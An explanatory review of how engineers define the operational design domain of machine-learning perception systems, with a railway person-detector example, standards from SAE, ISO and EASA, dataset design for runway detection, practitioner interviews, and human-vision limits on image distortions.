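# Identifying the Operational Design Domain of AI-Based Perception Systems from Human Factors and Real-World Data

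## What is an operational design domain, and what does it mean for a learned perception component?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. If a car maker restricts a self-driving feature to motorways in daylight and dry weather, those restrictions are part of the feature's ODD. The term first became common in automated driving, and engineers in rail and aviation later adopted it. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect and which tests to run. Regulators need it to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and operators need it to know when they must not rely on the system.

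Stating these conditions is harder when part of the system has learned its task from data. A perception component turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "person, 60 m ahead". Today it usually contains a deep neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training tunes these values until the network's outputs match labelled examples. Whether the network recognises a person in fog depends largely on those examples, because no engineer writes a rule for it. The limits of what it can recognise may not match the categories people use to describe the world, such as "fog" or "dusk".

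### A detector of people on a railway track

Consider a camera behind the windscreen of a regional train, and a neural network that marks people on the track in each image. Its maker might declare these conditions:

- train speed up to 80 km/h;
- daylight or dusk, with at least 50 lux at track level;
- visibility of at least 150 m;
- open line, with no tunnels and no curve tighter than 500 m in radius.

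The list does not specify whether the detector must cope with raindrops on the windscreen, a low sun over wet rails, or a worker in dark clothing kneeling beside the rail. A reader cannot tell whether the maker left these cases out on purpose or never thought of them.

The meaning of "works" also matters, because the component can make two kinds of error. A missed detection occurs when a person is on the track and the component reports nobody. A false alarm occurs when the component reports a person but there is only a signal post or a shadow. The train then brakes unnecessarily, and after enough false alarms the driver may stop taking the warnings seriously. Most detectors give each candidate object a confidence score, and engineers set the threshold above which the component reports the object. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

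Detection range, the greatest distance at which the component reports people with a stated reliability, links these errors to the train's stopping distance. Suppose the train brakes at 0.7 m/s² after a delay of two seconds. From 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, it covers 44 m during the delay and 22.2² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 353 m while braking, about 400 m in all. From 40 km/h the total is about 110 m. A detector that finds everyone within 150 m is therefore adequate at 40 km/h but detects people far too late at 80 km/h, so a safety engineer can learn little from an error rate given without a distance.

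Not every error endangers someone. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) explain how a network's weakness can lead to danger, using terms from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise in a system free of faults. The network has a functional insufficiency, for instance because its training data contained no signs of a certain kind. A triggering condition, here an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop, activates the weakness. The network then fails to recognise the sign, which is an output insufficiency, and the car may drive on. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also orders a stop, the car stops and no harm follows. Similarly, a railway detector that reports a crouching worker as a cow causes no harm if the train brakes for cows.

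### How SAE, ISO and EASA define the term

The definition of an operational design domain (ODD) that the car industry commonly accepts comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from the engineering society SAE International. As Abrecht and colleagues quote it, the ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions may concern the environment, geography or time of day, and may require certain traffic or road characteristics to be present or absent. Because the definition applies to features, a single car can have several ODDs, such as one for motorway driving and another for parking.

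The draft of ISO 34503 describes the ODD in two ways, one based on what a system can do and the other on what it is meant to do. The draft's introduction, in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), describes the ODD as the conditions within which an automated driving system can perform the driving task safely. The draft's scope, like the abstract of the published standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), refers instead to the conditions within which the system "is designed to function". For a mechanical brake, the two sets of conditions are close because an engineer can calculate what the brake will do. For a learned detector, they can differ. It may fail at dusk even though its maker designed it for dusk, and it may work well in tunnels even though nobody designed it for them. Most of the difficulty in identifying a perception component's ODD lies in finding out how far the conditions it was designed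 for match those it can handle.

ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary and a format for describing the intended operating conditions. ISO aims it mainly at Levels 3 and 4, where the system does all of the driving within its ODD; at Level 5 the ODD has no limits. The standard excludes test procedures and monitoring requirements for these conditions. A developer can use it to state how much rain the system tolerates, but has to determine that amount by other means.

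In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "operational domain" for the conditions for which engineers design the whole AI-based system. It reserves "operational design domain" (ODD) for the system's "AI/ML constituent", a bounded set of hardware or software items that includes at least one machine-learning model, together with the conventional processing before and after it. The constituent's ODD is a set of operating parameters with "the range and distribution" within which the constituent is meant to operate. Unlike SAE's wording, this definition includes distribution, so the developer must specify how often conditions occur as well as which ones are allowed.

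These documents differ in status. The April 2021 edition of J3016 appears to be the latest. ISO and SAE jointly issued the same taxonomy as PAS 22736, and ISO's catalogue now lists *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) as "to be revised". DIN, the German standards institute, lists a successor project under the same title that began in August 2023. ISO 34503 is a published standard, still in its first edition from August 2023. EASA's text is guidance, and the agency describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed. In June 2026 it released a Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to further techniques and to advanced automation, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. EASA (2026) still listed it as proposed in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September. Binding rules may follow by a separate route. In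 November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

### From the system's domain to the component's

EASA uses "operational domain" for roughly what SAE and ISO call an ODD, which can cause confusion, so it helps to distinguish three terms. The operational domain, in the sense that fits all three industries, is everything the system can encounter where it runs, including conditions nobody designed it for. On the railway line, it includes November fog and the tunnel at kilometre 31. The system's ODD covers the conditions for which the maker designed the whole system, including the camera, network, brakes and any further sensors. The component ODD covers the design conditions of the learned detector alone.

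When fog reduces visibility to below 150 m, the train has left its ODD but is still in its operational domain. Engineers call this an ODD exit. The fallback is what the system or a person then does to reach a safe state, such as slowing to walking pace.

The size of a person in the image shows why a component needs its own domain. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 4,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide appears 1.7 × 4,000 / 400 = 17 pixels tall and 5 pixels wide at a distance of 400 m. At 110 m, the same person measures about 62 by 18 pixels. If vibration smears the image sideways by 4 pixels, the figure is still clear enough at 110 m, but at 400 m the smear is almost as wide as the figure. The list that the maker gave to the railway includes neither height in pixels nor blur, though both may determine whether the detector finds the person.

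EASA lets developers add such parameters at the constituent level, and names camera brightness, contrast and blur from vibration as examples. It also asks applicants to trace the constituent's parameters back to those of the system where a counterpart exists. In the rail example, blur has no direct counterpart, but it depends on speed and track condition. Without a record of that link, the railway has no way to apply a limit on blur. With one, the developer can tell the railway which worn sections of line the detector cannot handle.

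The ranges at the two levels need not match either. The component's range can be narrower than the system's if the model meets its performance requirements in only part of the system's domain. In our example, the train might be approved for heavy rain while the camera-based detector handles only light rain. Something else, such as a radar, a lower speed, or the driver, then has to cover the difference. In exceptional cases, the component's range can also be wider. EASA allows this where it improves the model, so a developer might train the detector on darker images than the train will encounter to make it more dependable near the system's limit.

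How to get from the system's ODD to the component's ODD remains unsettled. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes this allocation of conditions to the layers that contain machine learning as less well understood than the corresponding step in conventional aircraft development. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, still found only limited guidance from EASA on how to turn assumptions about the system into requirements on the learned part. EASA expects developers to refine the component ODD repeatedly as they learn from training what the model can do, and suggests that they might stop once the model meets certain performance requirements. This is practical, but it lets developers shrink the domain until the model passes, so someone then has to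 check that the remaining domain still covers the intended use.

### Taxonomy and ontology

The taxonomy of a written ODD lists the parameters, arranges them in a hierarchy and gives each a range. ISO's 2022 draft groups them into scenery (fixed features such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions (weather, particles in the air, illumination, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Rainfall, for example, comes under weather, and a developer might give it a range of 0 to 2.5 mm per hour. This taxonomy was written for roads, so a railway ODD has to replace "lane" and "roundabout" with its own entries.

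The ontology states how the parameters constrain one another. Speed and visibility in the rail example show why it is needed. Read separately, the maker's ranges permit 80 km/h in 150 m of visibility. The train needs about 400 m to stop at that speed, so this corner of the domain is deadly even if the detector performs perfectly. The remedy is a rule that connects the two parameters:

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ R

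Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking, a the deceleration and R the detection range in the current visibility. With t = 2 s, a = 0.7 m/s² and R = 150 m, the maximum permitted speed is about 47 km/h.

Mathematically, the taxonomy defines a box, R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ, with one side for each parameter's range. The ontology removes the parts of the box that break a rule. EASA likewise notes that the range of one parameter could depend on the value of another, and it asks experts to review these dependencies along with the ranges. ISO's draft has headings for conditional statements and for relationships between attributes. Experts need particular skill to choose the parameters and rules before any operating data exist.

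Five parameters with ten steps each give 100,000 combinations, and rules also save work by excluding the many that never occur, such as snowfall at 25 °C. But a rule that wrongly excludes a combination removes it from both the training data and the tests, so nobody will notice the mistake before the train runs.

### Why "light rain" is not a set of pixels

Even a complete taxonomy with sound rules describes the world, but the network receives only images. Abrecht and colleagues therefore use two distributions. The ODD distribution, which can be written as O(W), describes how often properties of the world occur, where W is the set of these properties, such as weather, road features and kinds of traffic. The sensor data distribution, S_k(X, Y | W), describes what sensor k delivers in that world, where X stands for the possible inputs, such as pixels, and Y for the labels that the component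 should produce. A camera and a laser scanner on the same train share an ODD distribution but have very different sensor data distributions.

"Light rain" belongs to O(W). In the camera image it may appear as droplets on the glass, a grey veil over distant objects, mirror-like reflections on the sleepers, or hardly at all, depending on the wiper, the exposure time and the position of the sun. A smear of grease on the windscreen can produce nearly the same image on a dry day as drizzle does. A rain gauge can confirm that the train is inside the declared range, but not that the camera images resemble the network's training images.

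Specifying the permitted images directly, without a verbal description, is infeasible because there are too many possible images. A colour image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has roughly 15 million digits. Nearly all of them are noise, and no one can list which of the rest show a rainy railway line. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description at the level of meaning, and that it is practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the world. They propose the more modest use of guiding data collection. Developers record many real situations that fit the description, and the details nobody specified vary by chance. Test tracks and synthetic images serve this purpose less well because they vary mostly in ways that somebody thought to include.

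An outlier lies outside the range of at least one declared parameter, and simple checks can catch it if a sensor measures that parameter. EASA uses the word "novelty" for an input that lies inside every declared range but belongs outside the ODD, as the developers would have seen had they included one more parameter. Low sun on wet rails would be a novelty if all four of the maker's conditions held and the glare still blinded the camera. Such an image may also be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data used to develop the model, even though the train has not left its written domain.

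How often each condition occurs, called its exposure, matters as well as the range of conditions. If p(w) is the share of operation in condition w and m(w) is the rate of missed detections in that condition, the overall rate is the sum of p(w) · m(w) over all conditions. For example, a detector might miss 1% of people in daylight and 20% at dusk. On a line with 2% of its running time at dusk and the rest in daylight, the overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.4%. Under a winter timetable with 20% of running time at dusk, the rate rises to 4.8%, even though the written ODD, the network and the camera have not changed.

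Developers see only samples of these distributions, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that the samples may differ systematically from the real world, especially for rare events. The distributions also drift. An ageing sensor changes the images even if the world stays the same. The world can also change, as it did when electric scooters arrived. Detectors trained on data without scooters would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

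### Two uses of human factors

Human factors is the study of how human abilities, limits and working conditions affect performance. It contributes to the definition of an ODD in two separate ways.

Researchers can use human performance as a benchmark for the machine. For example, they might measure how far away train drivers notice a person on the track at dusk. If drivers manage 300 m and the detector 200 m, the maker can improve the detector or exclude dusk from the component ODD. But matching the human baseline does not by itself establish safety. A train travelling at 80 km/h needs about 400 m to stop, so a driver who notices the person at 300 m cannot stop in time either. Equal performance in ordinary conditions also does not show how the detector performs in conditions where people and networks fail differently. One of the triggering conditions that Abrecht and colleagues discuss is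 an adversarial patch, a pattern that causes a network to miss a stop sign that a human driver would probably still read.

The other use treats the human operator as part of the system. If the detector only warns and the driver applies the brake, the driver's response time adds to the stopping distance. Increasing the response time from two seconds to six raises the required range at 80 km/h from about 400 m to nearly 490 m, where the network must detect a person only 14 pixels tall. EASA asks applicants to document who will use the system, what training and skills those users are assumed to have, and how tasks are divided between person and machine. In its September 2026 paper, EASA adds that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

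It is harder to decide whether a driver's alertness should count among the operating conditions, partly because the standards assign roles according to a system's design. Under SAE's definitions, a person who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is engaged is still the driver. Human-factors researchers have to find out whether the person responsible for watching was actually doing so, and a baseline from alert volunteers who expect a figure on the track is a poor guide to a driver who has looked at an empty line for three hours.

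## How do engineers draw up the domain before they have operating data?

Before the first train runs, engineers already know what the detector is for, what the operating rules require and how earlier equipment failed, so they can write a first version of the ODD. They describe the job (the concept of operations), list the conditions that might matter, give each one a range, and remove combinations that cannot occur or that the system could not handle. They then check the draft against possible accidents in a hazard analysis and turn what remains into requirements for training and test data. In practice they don't follow these steps strictly in order, because what they find in the last step often requires them to change the first.

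### The job comes first

Rail had no counterpart to the road standard ISO 34503 when Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024) set out to write one in *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*. They first settled what an automated train has to do, starting from a list of train drivers' tasks that a German research project had derived from the national operating rules. Under "monitoring the track", the list covered detecting people and objects but not classifying an object or reacting to it, so they added both. A shunting locomotive, for example, has to tell people from wagons because it must stop for a person but run up against the wagon it is about to couple. They then went through ISO 34503 attribute by attribute, kept what also held for trains, adapted what they could and dropped the rest.

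The concept of operations can also show that a detector is the wrong tool. Because trains brake so slowly, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon consider on-board perception suitable only for trains running on sight, which means slowly enough to stop within the visible distance, and for specific situations such as entering a station. The regional train from the earlier example needs 400 m to stop from 80 km/h and may have only 150 m of visibility, so it is not running on sight. Its maker can cap the speed, or keep the full speed and use the detector only for tasks where even a late detection is useful, such as sounding the whistle or reporting a collision.

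The rail taxonomy keeps the road standard's scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and adds a fourth group, operational conditions. This group covers whether the train carries passengers or freight, whether it is shunting, and which duties it performs beyond driving, such as supervising the doors. A detector developed for shunting therefore needs new tests before it is used in passenger service, even on the same track in the same weather. Many entries in the other groups are specific to railways, such as rails painted white against the heat, ice hanging from the overhead line, extra rails for a second track gauge, and a derailed wagon.

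Once a developer includes a zone, such as a branch line, the framework treats everything that belongs to the zone as part of the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. The maker in our example excluded tunnels but did not mention level crossings, so the detector has to cope with level crossings. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon built the framework for the German network from the literature and their own experience of testing automated trains, not from measurements of where detectors fail. They offer it as a starting point for a standard.

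### Ranges and forbidden combinations

Many of the ranges come from meteorology. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6 mm, heavy up to 50 mm, violent up to 100 mm, and a cloudburst above that. Snowfall is light if visibility exceeds 1 km and heavy if it drops below 500 m. Daylight means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux, so the maker's limit of 50 lux falls in twilight.

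Such classes make documents comparable, but a camera may need finer ones. If the detector can see as far as the snow allows, the braking rule from the previous section permits about 85 km/h at 450 m visibility and about 25 km/h at 50 m, yet both distances fall under "heavy snow". A developer who only lists heavy snow as permitted therefore gives no useful information about speed.

When a regulation sets a performance requirement, engineers can derive a limit of the domain from it. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri did this for an automated lane-keeping system in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*. UN Regulation 157 allows such systems to drive at up to 130 km/h and requires a forward detection range of at least 150 m at that speed. In a driving simulator, a roof-mounted camera reached 204.8 m by day but only 135.0 m at night, so they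 excluded night driving for the camera-only car. Adding a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, raised the night range to 193.4 m.

Anyone can audit this derivation, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from simulated village scenes and gives maximum distances but no rate of missed detections. The derivation may also exclude more than necessary. The regulation sets different minimum ranges for different speeds, so a lower speed limit at night might have been enough.

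Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon list no combinations of weather conditions, but they insist that developers take them into account. Whoever writes the domain's rules should record why each combination is excluded. Snowfall at 25 °C is impossible, so nobody needs to prepare for it. A passenger train travelling at 80 km/h in a shunting yard would break the operating rules, but someone may eventually break them. A train can also travel at 80 km/h in fog with 150 m of visibility. The manufacturer excludes that combination only for safety, so it has to provide a fallback.

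### Hazards and triggering conditions

In a hazard analysis, engineers start with a possible harm and work back to the situations that could lead to it. For the railway detector, the obvious hazard is that the component fails to report a person in time and the train hits them. Engineers judge how severe the harm would be, how often the train meets such a situation (the exposure), and whether the driver or anybody else could still prevent it. One engineer interviewed for *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) suggested using the exposure estimates to decide how far the ODD should extend.

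In the earlier example, the detector had a miss rate of 1% in daylight and 20% at dusk. If the railway expects its trains to meet a person on the track six times a year in daylight and twice at dusk, the detector would miss 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 people a year in daylight and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 at dusk. Dusk would account for a quarter of the encounters but almost nine-tenths of the misses. The maker might exclude dusk from the domain, slow the train at dusk, or collect far more images taken at dusk. Before operation begins, though, the encounter frequencies are guesses, and an error in the dusk figure matters more because each additional encounter at dusk adds twenty times as much risk as one in daylight.

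The analysis also has to name the triggering conditions. Engineers can look for candidates by going through the taxonomy entry by entry and asking how each one affects the light, the camera, the network and the brakes. Rain, for example, affects the braking distance as well as the image. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon's work suggests further candidates, such as a different track surface, which can produce abnormal sensor images, and extra rails for a second gauge, which can cause problems for a system that looks for rails.

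For each candidate condition, the team can exclude it, change the system, or keep the condition and require data that include it. In this walkthrough, the team can find only the conditions its members can imagine. Engineers need experiments on the model itself to find weaknesses specific to the network, which no train driver would guess.

### A million combinations

If the team chooses ten parameters with four levels each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Recording one minute of each would take almost two years of continuous driving, even if the team never had to wait for the right weather.

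Software testers often shorten such lists by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Every light level then occurs at least once with every rain level, every rain level with every kind of clothing, and so on. Ten parameters with four levels each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 level pairs to cover. A single test sets all ten parameters and covers 45 level pairs. At least 16 tests are needed, because each test covers only one of the 16 combinations for any two parameters. Search programs find complete lists of about 30 tests, and the team can record or render 30 scenes in a few weeks.

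Such a list can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. It will include a scene with low sun and wet rails, one with low sun and dark clothing, and one with wet rails and dark clothing, but it may include none with all three. Ten parameters form 120 triples, each with 64 combinations of levels, which makes 7,680 combinations in total. Each test covers one combination per triple, so 30 tests cover at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of them. A single trial also gives little information about the miss rate, because a detector that misses one person in five under some pair of conditions will still pass it four times out of five. Covering pairs is therefore a sensible way to choose the first scenes, but passing them is weak evidence that the detector is reliable in them.

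Engineers can instead divide the domain into small sub-domains, or micro-ODDs. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and colleagues credit the idea to Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), who set separate bounds on safety-relevant parameters in each sub-domain and tied the sub-domains to validation tests.

On the railway line, setting separate limits for different conditions lets the train run faster when conditions are good. Suppose the detector reaches 400 m in clear daylight and 150 m at dusk, and fallen leaves cut the braking rate from 0.7 to 0.4 m/s². The braking rule then allows 80 km/h on a clear dry day, 47 km/h at dusk on dry rails and about 37 km/h at dusk on leaves. If the maker wrote one set of limits for the whole domain, the train could run at no more than about 37 km/h all year.

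Splitting the domain reduces the number of combinations only when a sub-domain makes some parameters irrelevant. Fixing three of the ten parameters gives 64 sub-domains with 16,384 combinations each, which is still about a million in total. In a long tunnel, however, rain, snow, cloud and the angle of the sun don't matter, and the remaining six parameters have only 4,096 combinations. Splitting also means that the train must identify which sub-domain it is in, and the team must test the transitions between them, such as when a camera adjusted to the tunnel is exposed to full daylight at the exit.

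### Six kinds of data

Once the team has set the limits, it has to decide what data to collect on either side of them. For this purpose, Kaakai and colleagues characterise a domain by its data rather than by driving scenarios. They sort the parameters into three groups: environmental ones outside the aircraft, operational ones such as altitude or pitch, and system health. The health parameters cover whether the system must still work with faults such as a failed sensor. For the train, a scratched windscreen or a weak headlamp would belong in this last group.

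One example is a learned function for the take-off phase. The component, which consists of the model and its conventional processing, must handle speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. Too few take-off data exist for altitudes below sea level, so the developers restrict the model itself to 0 feet and above. The data that can then occur fall into six categories.

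| Category | Meaning | Example in the model's take-off domain |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at 0 ft |
| Inlier | A value that a data error has moved into the domain | 20,000 ft scaled wrongly to 2,000 ft |
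| Novelty | Inside every declared range, but outside if the domain had one more parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unexpectedly warm air |

Some corners are infeasible and count as outliers. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would have to be standing on a runway, and no runway is that high. The formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, so every edge case would also be a corner case. However, the examples all lie where two limits meet.

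The same condition can fall into different categories for a component and for the model inside it. For example, a take-off at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is a legitimate corner case for the component but an outlier for the model. The component therefore needs something besides the model, such as a filter and a conventional backup, to handle it.

An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the domain. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the product is meant for them too, the limit was wrong and should rise to Mach 0.5.

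Novelties cause the most trouble when experts define the domain. For example, the speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warmer air. A model that receives only Mach number and altitude then responds as if the situation were different. A monitor in the aircraft usually won't detect the difference. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if it could, the developers would already have made temperature a parameter. Protection therefore depends mostly on choosing the right parameters beforehand and correcting the list when tests or service experience reveal a gap.

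The scheme is clear because the flight envelope has two dimensions, so an engineer can draw it on paper and see which points lie on the boundary. An engineer cannot do the same for the set of all images of a runway on approach.

### From an approach path to pixels

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) attempted that translation for a system that works out an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. They concentrated on the system's first stage, a network that draws a box around the runway, and on LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset of mostly synthetic images with some real landing footage.

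The engineers started from aviation documents and defined an approach cone with six ranges, three for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude. An object detector cannot tell by itself which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they then restricted the domain to positions inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. They also required the runway to be fully visible and to have the "piano", the row of stripes behind the landing threshold. Even with these limits, the domain at the image level was still "the infinite set of all images" that a camera might record during a landing, which they called unexploitable.

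Geometry supplied the first usable image properties. If (X, Y, Z) is a corner of the runway, its position (u, v) in the image follows from

s · (u, v, 1)ᵀ = K · [R | t] · (X, Y, Z, 1)ᵀ

The extrinsic matrix [R | t] converts the point into the camera's coordinates and depends on the aircraft's position and attitude. The intrinsic matrix K contains the camera's focal length, and s is a scale factor. Each range in the approach cone therefore becomes a range of positions, sizes and shapes in the image.

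*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) uses images 1,024 pixels wide for the second version of the dataset, and its sample scenario has a 60° field of view. This gives a focal length of 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887 pixels. A runway 45 m wide is therefore 45 × 887 / 6,000 ≈ 7 pixels wide in the image at 6 km and about 143 pixels wide at 280 m.

Cappi and colleagues then asked which visual features people use to recognise a runway. Primary concepts, such as the four-sided shape and main markings, are features an object must have to be a runway. Secondary concepts, such as the control tower or tyre marks, help but may be absent. Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation, should make no difference. If a later analysis shows that the network relies on them, the developers should treat this as a bias and change the training data. Cappi and colleagues also proposed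 a list of features that suggest an object is not a runway, such as cars or a central barrier, which indicate a motorway. The lists vary with distance, since at several kilometres the markings are no longer visible and a motorway can look much like a runway.

From these properties they formulated four data quality requirements:

- **Source suitability:** the synthetic images must be fit to stand in for real camera images.
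- **Completeness:** the data must cover the operating conditions and scenarios.
- **Representativeness:** each parameter must span its full range with the specified distribution.
- **Accuracy:** the labels must mark the runway correctly.

The checks gave mixed results. The sampled positions filled the approach cone, the airports were spread around the world, and the labels were precise because the generator computed the runway corners geometrically. But few images showed the runway up close, which could bias training for the last seconds of the approach. To check representativeness, the team compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed represented the domain faithfully. This comparison cannot detect a flaw that both sets share. The team left the comparison of synthetic and real images to future work, although the validity of the whole dataset depends on it.

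The image-generation tools also shaped the domain. Google Earth Studio, the first image generator, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the system-level ODD to clear daylight. They later added a flight simulator that removed the technical obstacle. A limit like this is harmless as long as the document explains where it came from. Otherwise, a later reader might think someone had found night landings unsafe.

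Two later studies found weaknesses in the first version. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked its 12,212 training images against the declared approach cone and found only 7,868, about 64%, inside. Data can cover a whole domain and still include points outside it, so engineers have to check both that the data covers the domain and that it stays within it. Dario and colleagues could check only position and attitude, because the images carry no record of weather or lighting.

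Bougacha and colleagues objected that the way LARD sampled the cone led to unrealistic landings. They also objected to its use of single-runway airports, because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. They revised the cone as follows.

| Parameter | Cappi and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 148 m to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the threshold |
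| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24°, then ±18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30°, then ±15°, then ±10° near the runway |

They describe the new cone as tightened, but most of its angles are wider than in the 2024 table. The refinement is that the permitted roll and yaw now depend on distance, so the domain excludes a steep bank just before touchdown but allows one 5 km out. They also label a band of positions just outside the cone as the "Extended ODD", so that developers can examine what happens near the boundary.

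### What engineers report from practice

The LARD teams could write down each step, but in car companies the work passes between many people. Two interview studies led from Gothenburg describe that process. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people: seven at two suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four at car makers in Sweden, China and Japan, one at a Japanese research company and one at the Swedish Transport Administration. They coded the interviews by theme and kept the themes that a majority of a four-person focus group confirmed.

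It was even unclear whether to start with the use case or the ODD. One interviewee explored the context of a use case and derived the ODD from that. Another drafted a provisional ODD, chose use cases to fit it and adjusted both until they matched. Interviewees also complained that colleagues did not label their assumptions, so developers could mistake a guess about the surroundings for a fact. Phrases such as "good weather conditions" had no agreed meaning.

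The developers who write the perception functions know best what the technology can do, but they often had no part in defining the context. Interviewees said this uncertainty makes teams overly cautious, so they start with a very narrow ODD and widen it in small steps.

All 13 wanted more standardisation. Since then ISO 34503 has given them at least a common vocabulary.

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022, then discussed the findings in a workshop with about 20 people. ODDs came up in every interview. The sample was again small and limited to the automotive industry. The two studies also share researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

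The newer study adds detail about the last step, from the domain to the data. Engineers could often work out how accurate the system had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes to achieve it. One participant said there are so many translations between the function, the software and the data that "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another asked whether covering child pedestrians meant having enough children, enough sizes in the image, or enough variety among the children. Some clients asked for more accurate annotations than the images they supplied allowed.

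The term "edge case" is also ambiguous. These engineers used it for rare situations, whereas Kaakai and colleagues use it for a value exactly at a limit, which may occur every day. A supplier who promises to test all edge cases could therefore test for one meaning when the customer expected the other.

Several participants no longer try to complete the specification first. They begin with rough requirements, drive or simulate, and revise the requirements when the vehicle does something they had not foreseen. One participant said his team uses the ODD to guide data collection. If the model performs poorly at night or in snow, the team selects more samples from those conditions. He said some data, such as images containing animals, are still hard to get.

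## How can human vision set the range of image conditions a system must handle?

The engineers in the previous section could derive limits for speed, rain or approach angle, but they had much less information for setting limits on image quality, such as how much blur a detector of people on the track must handle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used human vision to set such limits in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their rule is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's decision either. Their procedure for applying the rule starts from a list of hazards and ends with a requirement that a program can check.

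### From a hazard to a measured change

The procedure first links visual hazards to operations on an image. Hu and colleagues took the hazards from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 entries for computer vision. Each entry names a place in the chain from light source to algorithm, a property at that place, and a way the property can deviate. For a badly focused lens, entry 1018, the place is the observer (the camera) and the property is its focus. Hu and colleagues removed entries about the algorithm, the number of observers and time, because altering a single image cannot reproduce them, and 954 entries remained.

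They then compared 50 image transformations from two software collections with the checklist. Of these, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. They tested eight, each for a different entry: defocus blur, frost, Gaussian noise (random speckle), brightness, contrast, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. A poster by Hu, Marsso and colleagues on the same method gives a simple example. From the hazard "frost on the windshield", the engineer extracts the scene change, frost, and looks for a transformation that adds artificial frost. *What to Check* (2022), a separate paper by the group, is about this selection.

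The strength setting of a transformation is a poor measure of its effect. Brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one washes them out. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change Δv between an original picture x and its altered version x′:

Δv(x, x′) = 0, if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives a change. A value of 1 means all of it survives, and a higher value means the change improved the picture. VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite when people cannot see the change. In the poster's frost examples, a picture with a Δv of 0.005 has barely changed, it is still reasonable to expect a machine to recognise one at 0.71, and people cannot recognise one at 0.96.

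### What people tolerated

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern between pictures limited further processing in the brain. For each transformation, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers in total. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers repeated the experiment for four transformations with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images.

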